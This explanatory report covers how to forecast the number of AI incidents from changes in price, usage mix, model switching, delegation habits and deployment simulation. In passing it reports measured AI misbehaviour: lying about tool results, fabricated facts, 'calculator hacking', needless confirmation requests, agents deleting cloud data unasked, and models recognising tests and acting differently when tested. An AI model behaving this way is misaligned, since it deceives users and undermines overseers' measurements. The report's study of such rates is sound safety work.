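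Suppose prices have been falling by 40% a year and the forecaster now expects a fall of 70%. The expected price after a year is half the price on trend (0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5). With an elasticity of −0.5, the forecaster should raise the baseline by 41%. Applying the elasticity to the whole 70% would raise it by 83% and count the response to the usual 40% fall twice.

The uncertainty matters more when the price change is larger. If the price ends up 20% below the trend, the short-run range implies between 2% and 28% more use, and leaving out the response may do little harm. If it ends up 90% below, the range implies use between 1.3 and almost 13 times the baseline. No single elasticity is good enough for planning in that case, so the forecaster should plan for both ends of the range, then narrow it by measuring the actual response in the first weeks after the cut. That measurement needs careful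 interpretation, because early use may come from customers switching from other providers or from a few very large customers.

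## Modelling changes in who uses AI and how they use it

An elasticity helps a forecaster predict total use, but the number of incidents also changes when some segments grow faster than others, users switch models, or people supervise the same model less closely.

### When segments grow at different rates

Suppose segment A has 90 million uses a month with 1 incident per 100,000 uses, and segment B has 10 million with 20 incidents per 100,000. Over the next year, A's use grows by 10% and B's doubles.

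| Segment | Uses now | Incidents now | Uses next year | Incidents next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 million | 900 | 99 million | 990 |
| B | 10 million | 2,000 | 20 million | 4,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 2,900 | 119 million | 4,990 |

The average incidence is now 2.9 per 100,000 uses. A forecaster who predicted the 119 million uses exactly but kept that average would expect about 3,450 incidents, which is 31% too low. Total use rises by 19%, while the change in mix raises the average incidence by 45%, to 4.2 per 100,000.

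Using the old average can also make the forecast too high. If A doubled and B grew by 10%, there would be 191 million uses and 4,000 incidents, but the forecast would be about 5,540 incidents. Adding a standard safety margin to every forecast therefore doesn't fix the problem, because the forecaster has to know which segment is growing.

Composition effects can also mislead a safety team that monitors a live product. If the developer improves the model and incidence falls by a fifth in both segments, the growth in the table would still raise the average from 2.9 to about 3.4 per 100,000. A team that tracked only the average would wrongly conclude that the new model was less safe. The team can avoid this mistake by applying the new rates to last year's mix, which gives an average of 2.3.

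If both segments kept growing at these rates for a second year, a forecast using the old average would predict less than half of the incidents. But the overall average cannot exceed 20 per 100,000, the rate in segment B, so its growth slows once B accounts for most of the use.

Such a shift may well occur in the use of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls, which are individual actions such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other industry for more than a few percent. Programmers can test code before they release it, but checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing the work. If agent use grows faster in those industries than in programming, incidence and severity could both rise without any change in the agents.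 Customer support's rapid rise in Ramp's spending data shows that a small segment can quickly become a large one.

### Switching between models

Incidence can also change when the same people do the same work with a different model. For example, the most advanced models' share of Ramp customers' tokens fell from 53% to 45%. Ramp's Ara Kharazian told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that company defaults were steering employees towards mid-range models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. A new default can switch a whole workforce to another model in a day, including people who never look at prices, so this kind of change is likely to come in jumps.

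The fall is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks. The share peaked in August, and Ramp notes that 45% was still higher than at the start of July. Ramp's later figures show the advanced models' share of spending rising slightly, from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. YipitData, which analyses company spending, found large cloud customers moving towards high-end models earlier in 2026. If total tokens grew by 18% while the share fell, the advanced models processed as many tokens as before.

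Other groups of customers have switched much more. On Vercel's service, which routes developers' requests to different models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in September, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026). Those tokens made up only 14% of spending. At about the same time, only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer open-weight models. A forecaster who applied Vercel's trend to ordinary businesses would greatly overestimate how many had switched.

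Cheap models may also add to existing use instead of replacing it. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of businesses using platforms that offer open-weight models also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee in June, up 21% in a month and about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Some may still have moved particular jobs to cheaper models, which total spending wouldn't show. But a forecaster who subtracted all their open-weight use from their use of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably underestimate total risk exposure.

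It also matters which tasks move between models. Demirer and colleagues used an index of benchmark results to score the models that OpenRouter's customers chose for different kinds of work. The average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. A cheap model's low failure rate may therefore partly reflect the easy work people give it. If a company starts sending programming by default to a model that was mostly used for translation, the model's old failure rate no longer applies.

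Even so, switching between tiers often has a small effect on the total. If mid-range models misbehaved twice as often as the most advanced ones, the fall in the most advanced models' share from 53% to 45% would raise the average rate of misbehaviour by about 5%, or by 11% if they misbehaved five times as often. A forecaster can usually leave out a shift of this size unless the tiers also differ greatly in how severe the misbehaviour is.

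New releases cause larger changes. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on sale in February 2025, so a failure rate measured on a popular model can be out of date within a year. Demirer and colleagues also found that new versions of Sonnet mainly replaced use of older versions, whereas Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately displacing other models. The forecaster can therefore keep the volume of use and replace the incidence for an upgrade like Sonnet's, but should add new volume for a release like Google's or xAI's.

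Businesses don't necessarily adopt the most capable model quickly. A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable model, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Sol, OpenAI's equivalent, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributes Fable's lower share to its price, which was about twice Sol's.

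Changing models also takes work. Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un singur click* reports an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a live application. Of those, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra technical work. In 45% of cases, the company saw performance fall, had to rebuild part of the application, or went back to the old model.

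Consumers can leave an AI provider more easily than companies can. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million Americans and found that AI companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, and that switching rose around major releases. Forecasts should therefore allow for sudden moves by subscribers when a new model comes out, but for a delay of weeks or months in companies' live applications.

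### Changes in delegation and checking

People may also stay with one model and delegate more to it. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's request and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

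The figures don't show how much any one person changed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to approve everything from the start. Some of the rise may also come from people finding a setting they already wanted.

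Anthropic's data on long turns avoid some of these problems. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust or ambition contributed. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so a forecaster who tracked only typical use would have missed this increase.

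From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests the newcomers may be part of the reason. Newcomers can change an average substantially. Suppose experienced users approve everything in 40% of their sessions. If beginners, who do so in 20% of theirs, then add an equal number of sessions, the overall rate falls to 30% without anyone becoming more careful. Forecasters should therefore track habits by length of experience.

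The extra harm from less checking depends on how good the checking was. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. They stopped only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

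If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, raising automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would increase the number that get through by only about 3%, assuming nothing else checks them. If reviewers caught 90%, the same change would increase that number by almost two-thirds. So a large change in behaviour may hardly affect a forecast if the old behaviour gave little protection.

The testers had none of their own work at risk and were probably less careful than they would be in their jobs. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so at least some of them read the plans. Many people also avoid the requests altogether. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched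 off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on several plans. A separate program now checks each action and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands that the testers saw. This one product decision changed how a large group of users supervises agents, and no trend from the previous winter would have predicted the change. "Automatic approval" now refers to something much safer than it did in the February study, so a forecaster shouldn't combine the two into one series.

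### Risk compensation

Better safeguards may encourage riskier use. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American safety standards for new cars had led people to drive more aggressively. He concluded that the extra accidents offset almost all the lives the standards should have saved. The idea that people take more risks when they feel safer is called risk compensation.

A forecaster can write the effect on harm like this, if severity stays the same:

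**Harm after the safeguard ÷ harm before = (1 − fall in incidence) × (1 + rise in risky use)**

If a safeguard halves the rate of incidents per risky use and people respond with 20% more risky uses, harm falls by 40% instead of 50%. Risky use would have to double to cancel that safeguard's benefit, and rise tenfold to cancel the benefit of one that prevents 90% of incidents. It is therefore much less plausible that increased use would fully offset a strong safeguard, unless people also start giving AI tasks where each failure does far more damage.

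Evidence from outside AI is mixed on whether safeguards lead people to take more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites evidence that new drivers crash more after skid training, perhaps because it makes them overconfident. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. The extent to which people offset a safeguard by taking more risks seems to depend on the safeguard, so an average from cars or sport would be a poor guide to AI.

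Several writers have applied the argument to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that safety features can lead operators to take more risks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers agents whose mistakes a system can easily undo. Developers gain speed by letting these agents guess, but someone else may pay for the computing and the clean-up. Both give reasons to expect risk compensation, but neither measures it.

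No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether AI safeguards make people take more risks. The closest evidence comes from automatic review in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Even if the extra output raised the 2.4% by a quarter, to 3.0%, it would still be less than half the rate with manual approval.

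That comparison counts against complete compensation, but it is far from a proper test. Users chose their own mode, so careful people may have preferred automatic review. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic published them to support its change of default. They also don't show whether people gave the agent riskier tasks, which is the behaviour in question.

A company could test for risk compensation by giving all users the same automatic review but telling only half of them about it. Both groups would have the same protection, so any difference in the tasks they handed over would come from feeling safer. Until someone runs this test, a sensible central forecast leaves risk compensation out. A pessimistic forecast might assume that it cancels half of a safeguard's benefit. If the safeguard halves incidence, risky use would then rise by 50%, and harm would fall by 25%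 instead of 50%.

### When incidents reduce use

Harm can also reduce later use. A company whose agent deletes its customer records may stop using agents, and its competitors may hesitate too. Insurance could weaken this feedback by paying for the damage, or strengthen it if premiums rise after a series of claims.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated changes in AI use among 300 invented firms over 300 days. A language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to buy AI services and insurance. These decisions depended on the firm's own past losses and on what happened to other firms. An AI agent carried out office tasks such as editing documents and cleaning up files, and fixed rules converted its mistakes into financial losses. The researchers ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, keeping everything else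 the same.

| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Losses that insurance could cover but didn't pay for | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

Average adoption over the whole period was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance, depending on the run. By the end, the gap had narrowed to about nine points, so insurance mostly made firms adopt sooner.

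Insurers paid $4.70 million in claims. If the $3.08 million is what remained after those payments, total losses were about $7.8 million with insurance, two-thirds more than without it. Individual firms were better protected, but more of them used AI for longer, so more went wrong. Insurance would therefore lower a forecast of bankruptcies but raise a forecast of incidents.

A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions, including consequences that are easy to overlook, such as higher total losses. It can't show how strongly real companies would react. Yuan and colleagues programmed uninsured losses to add to a firm's memory of harm and paid claims to reduce it, so some benefit from insurance was built in. They also held moral hazard constant, so insured firms couldn't become more careless, and the simulation provides no evidence about risk compensation. The nine-point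 gap should not go into a forecast as an estimate.

In the two-segment example, users would have to react very strongly to bad publicity for it to cancel the composition effect. If the rise in incidents led segment B to use AI 10% less than it otherwise would, there would be 4,590 incidents instead of 4,990. To bring the total down to the 3,450 that the old average predicted, B's growth would have to fall from 100% to 23%.

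### A transition table

A transition table combines these changes in one calculation by giving the share of people in each segment who will be in each of the others after a year. This one uses invented figures for a population of 100 million.

| Segment now | No AI next year | Chat only | Agent, user approves actions | Agent, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Chat only | 8% | 82% | 8% | 2% |
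| Agent, user approves actions | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Agent, no approval | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |

Each row adds up to 100%. To find the size of a segment next year, the forecaster multiplies each present segment by the percentage that will move into it, or stay in it, and adds the results. Suppose 40 million people now use no AI, 50 million only chat, 8 million approve their agents' actions and 2 million don't. The number using agents without approval next year is:

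**(40 × 0%) + (50 × 2%) + (8 × 25%) + (2 × 80%) = 4.6 million**

The forecaster then multiplies each segment by its incidence, here per 1,000 people a year.

| Segment | People now | People next year | Incidents per 1,000 people | Incidents now | Incidents next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40.0 million | 36.5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat only | 50.0 million | 49.1 million | 1 | 50,000 | 49,100 |
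| Agent, user approves actions | 8.0 million | 9.8 million | 10 | 80,000 | 98,000 |
| Agent, no approval | 2.0 million | 4.6 million | 20 | 40,000 | 92,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 100 million | | 170,000 | 239,100 |

The number of AI users rises by 6%, from 60 million to 63.5 million, but incidents rise by 41%. Applying the old incident rate per user to the new number of users would give about 180,000 incidents, which is a quarter too low.

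A forecaster who expects a price cut should raise the percentages for moves into the cheaper segment and use the elasticity for total use to check the size of the increase. Growing fear of incidents would raise the percentages in the "No AI" column. The incidence column changes when people give an agent different tasks or when a new model replaces the old one.

Published figures can narrow down some entries if interpreted carefully. The low retention rates that Egan and colleagues found are for single companies, so a subscriber who leaves ChatGPT for Claude counts as lost but may still belong in "Chat only". Lisk found that most substitution happens within the open-weight and proprietary groups, so a table that separates the two could start with small percentages for moves between them. Anthropic's 20% and 40% are shares of sessions at different levels of experience, so they don't directly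 give the share of people who stop approving actions in a year.

The main difficulty is that two surveys of segment sizes can't determine the percentages in the table. If a segment has 10 million people in both years, nobody may have moved, or 4 million may have left and another 4 million arrived. With four segments there are 12 percentages to estimate, because the last one in each row follows from the others, and the sizes in the second year give only three equations. Providers can fill the gap by following the same accounts over time. A forecaster without such records should use fewer segments. With two segments there are only two percentages to estimate, and a reasonable guess at one lets the forecaster calculate the other from the surveys.

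## Estimating how often models misbehave in ordinary use

A transition table needs an incidence for every segment. The developer can estimate it for a model already on sale by grading a sample of its replies, but has to predict it for an unreleased model. Ordinary safety tests predict it badly because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and because models can often recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard test suites as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

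### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, avoid both problems by starting from real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
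3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Grade.** Have another model, working from fixed instructions, check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After release, run the same grader on real replies from the new model.

The forecast therefore predicts how often the grader will flag misbehavior. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will miss about half both before and after release, and the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted one.

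The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and for that model Williams and colleagues forecast how often 20 categories of misbehaviour would occur. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine concern conduct such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

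The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. After release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The revised GPT-5.4 forecasts therefore could not have been fitted to the outcomes, though they were not strictly advance predictions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among harmful-content categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

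Of the six cases the difficult prompts missed, three were ties in which no model produced any extremist content in the test. When the difficult prompts did predict a direction, they were right in 7 of 10 cases. When the categories that changed less are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A forecaster could also just assume that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Against this no-change forecast, the simulation showed no overall gain for GPT-5.4. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of its best and worst results, per 100,000 replies:

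| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

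The overall result depends heavily on fabricated facts, because the scoring rule gives most weight to large errors in common misbehaviours. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. An earlier analysis slightly favoured the simulation, but only because someone had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. But before release, a forecaster can see only how much change the simulation predicts, not which categories will actually change that much. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 8 categories and was closer than the no-change forecast in only 4 of them. A large predicted change was therefore a good reason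 to investigate a category, but not yet to replace its old rate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed since the sample or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release period. The total error is then a product:

**Forecast ÷ observed rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ observed rate)**

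The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation. The second measures the effect of imperfect simulation, because the model and the period are the same. These effects can partly cancel. If changed conversations make a forecast 50% too high and imperfect simulation makes it 40% too low, the result is only 10% too low, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

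Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so imperfect simulation contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's. OpenAI has since corrected this mismatch.

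A factor of 2.5 still matters, since it would turn 600 expected incidents into 1,500. It also arose quickly, as the old conversations ended in January 2026 and the new ones began in mid-March. In the earlier releases, rates in the typical category varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users weren't necessarily responsible. Whatever the cause, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

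### Why this doesn't settle how users respond

The small effect of changed conversations is only weak evidence that forecasters can ignore users' responses, because the study compared closely related models. Someone who had used GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT could use GPT-5.4 in the same way, for much the same tasks. The comparison period also ended three weeks after release, which is too soon for many people to have found new uses for the model.

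The sample also left out the customers most likely to adjust their use when capability or price changes. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API access and Codex, so it contained hardly any of the automated work that grows when token prices fall. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects, and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, connected tools, world events and seasons can change what people ask. They describe each forecast as conditional on the sampled traffic and say their results are not evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do.

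They also repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which gives some idea of how much an outdated sample reduces accuracy. The WildChat conversations also came from different people, so the increase may partly reflect that difference as well as changing habits. Still, the result shows that an outsider can roughly estimate a model's misbehaviour in chat even from old public data.

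Even a perfect simulation would forecast only how often a model misbehaves. GPT-5.4 lied about tools at almost exactly the predicted rate, but the number of people who received such a reply also depends on how much people used the model.

### Results for later models

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published at release, and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. The forecast showed two significant changes, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was only 1.2-fold, so the simulation itself seems to have improved.

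The same card could not show whether the forecasts for GPT-5.5 had come true, because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the old forecasts with the new measurements. Anyone who wants to check forecasts later should therefore keep a working copy of the original grader and software.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared one simulation with another instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic, because errors common to both simulations then cancel. A forecaster can use the same idea to predict a rate:

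**Forecast rate = old model's observed rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)**

For hate, GPT-5.2's observed rate was 17.8 per 100,000 before statistical smoothing, and the simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The formula gives 31.2, which is closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. Over the nine harmful-content categories that have the necessary figures, the formula's typical error would have been about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the direct forecast and 1.6-fold for assuming no change. But the formula would have made the forecast worse about as often as better, so its advantage may be luck.

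OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applied the method to agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a language model to imitate tool responses so that the agent couldn't damage real systems. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on these simulations doesn't compare the results with later real use. It also warns that OpenAI's staff and outside customers use the agent differently, so a forecaster shouldn't apply Astra's rate of 63 serious flags per 100,000 tasks to the public.

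Agents may also notice that a task is simulated. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so some of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

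A forecast based on test results may be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can overstate how often such models misbehave.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample with no instances of a behaviour sets only an upper limit on its rate, which is about 3 divided by the sample size at 95% confidence. If 700,000 replies contain no instances, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 233,000, or nearly 4,300 instances in a billion replies.

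Developers can also have other AI systems search for prompts that cause a rare failure. Finding such a prompt shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely rare events are from queries that nearly cause them. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query that gets a refusal once might get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single reply to it will show the behaviour. One reply to each of 1,000 queries may not show the behaviour at all, but the elicitation probabilities show which queries came closest to causing it.

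Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, which spreads out the very small values:

**Score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))**

Among the highest scores, they expect a straight line:

**ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b**

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the score of the most dangerous query among *n*, they set the share to 1/*n* and solve. They chose this line because extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts it for many kinds of data.

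Along the line, −ln(probability) shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose tests show that the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1%. The values of −ln(probability) are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase extrapolates to larger numbers of queries.

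| Number of queries | −ln(probability) | Predicted highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A million queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 18 attempts, even though no query in the tests produced it more than about once in 1,000.

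To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit information about making the substance. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared the forecasts with the full set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

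That is useful for a behaviour nobody has seen, but it is far less precise than deployment simulation. Forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment from 1,000 test queries was harder, with an average error of about 20-fold (1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of the ten most dangerous, had an average error of about 300-fold. The ten highest scores can vary a lot from one test set to another, so a forecaster should repeat the calculation on several subsets before relying on the result.

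The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers adapt to the model, and that users may find new settings for it as it becomes more capable. In either case, the fitted line describes queries that people no longer send. The largest deployment in their tests was only about a thousand times the size of the test set, so extending the line to billions of queries assumes that the pattern holds at a scale they haven't checked.

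### How extra use changes the chance of a rare event

For a severe harm, the chance of even one occurrence may matter more than the average number. If each use independently has probability *p* of causing the harm, then over *n* uses:

**Chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10 million.

| Uses | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
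| 13.8 million | 1.38 | 75% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If uses grew 13.8-fold, as GPT-5.6 Luna's daily tokens did during its discounts, an unlikely event would become likely even though the model and *p* had not changed. A forecast that assumed fixed user behaviour would still put the event's probability at 9.5%.

Smaller responses to price raise the chance of at least one event by less. If the price halves, the short-run elasticities of −0.1 to −1.1 raise it from 9.5% to between 10% and 19%. Once the chance is about 95%, further growth in use hardly changes it, so the forecaster should switch to the expected number of events, which keeps rising in proportion to use.

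The formula also shows that a better demand forecast is more useful when *p* is known more precisely. At 13.8 million uses, a 1.5-fold error in *p* in either direction puts the probability between 60% and 87%. A 20-fold error, the average that Jones and colleagues found for whole deployments, puts it between 7% and almost 100%. With *p* that uncertain, estimating the elasticity more precisely would add little, and the forecaster would do better to test more queries.

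The formula assumes that uses are independent, but this is often untrue as use grows. A company that sends the same prompt a million times adds far fewer than a million separate chances of failure, because all the runs are probably harmless if the prompt is harmless, and many may fail together if it isn't. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, but a failure is more likely to come with many others.

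New uses may also have a different *p*. With small probabilities, the forecaster can add up the expected events in each segment and then calculate:

**Chance of at least one event ≈ 1 − e^(−total expected events)**

Suppose the original million uses keep their rate of 1 in 10 million, and the other 12.8 million come from people doing safer work, at a rate of 1 in 100 million. The expected number of events is then 0.228, and the chance of at least one is 20%, compared with 75% if every use had the original rate. If the new users' rate is instead 1 in a million, the expected number is 12.9, and at least one event is almost certain.

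### Reweighting rates by segment

If a simulation records which segment each conversation belongs to, the forecaster can adjust its overall rate for an expected change in the mix:

**Forecast incidence = sum over segments of (expected share of use × measured incidence)**

This is the same as weighting each sampled conversation by its segment's expected share divided by that segment's share of the sample. The following example uses invented results from 400,000 simulated replies.

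| Segment | Replies in sample | Flags | Flags per 100,000 | Share of sample | Expected share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 280,000 | 28 | 10 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Work documents | 100,000 | 30 | 30 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Personal advice | 20,000 | 20 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 4 |

The whole sample has 78 flags, or 19.5 per 100,000. With the expected shares, the forecast is (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 30) + (0.2 × 100) = 34 per 100,000, which is 74% higher than the sample's rate. If total use also grows by 50%, the number of incidents rises about 2.6-fold.

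The work goes in this order:

1. Choose segments that both the simulation and the use forecast can identify. If the use forecast separates free and paid accounts, the conversation records have to show the type of account.
2. Simulate the new model and calculate its incidence in each segment. Where real rates for the old model are available, correct for errors in the simulation by comparing two simulations, as above.
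3. Take the expected shares from the transition table or from separate growth forecasts, in the same units as the incidence.
4. Multiply and add, then multiply by total use to get the number of incidents.
5. After release, check the shares and the incidences separately. A total can be right because one was too high and the other too low.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when it gives a large weight to a small group. In the example, personal advice supplies more than half of the forecast but only 20 of the flags. The standard error rises from 11% of the original rate to 14% of the reweighted one. Drawing a third of the sample from each segment would reduce it to about 8% with the same number of replies. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce rare failures, then correcting for the oversampling.

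The method also assumes newcomers to a segment behave like the people already in it. If cautious people asked for personal advice first and desperate people come later, the rate of 100 will be too low. Splitting the segment by account age or type of request may help, if each part still has enough flags for a usable rate.

Weighting can't correct for a use that is missing from the sample, because calculating its weight would require dividing by a sample share of zero, and its incidence of misbehavior is unknown. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Replaying conversations in which a person types each request doesn't measure how often an agent will misbehave when it runs continuously. Calculator hacking is a smaller example, since it could appear only in conversations where the model had a browser tool.

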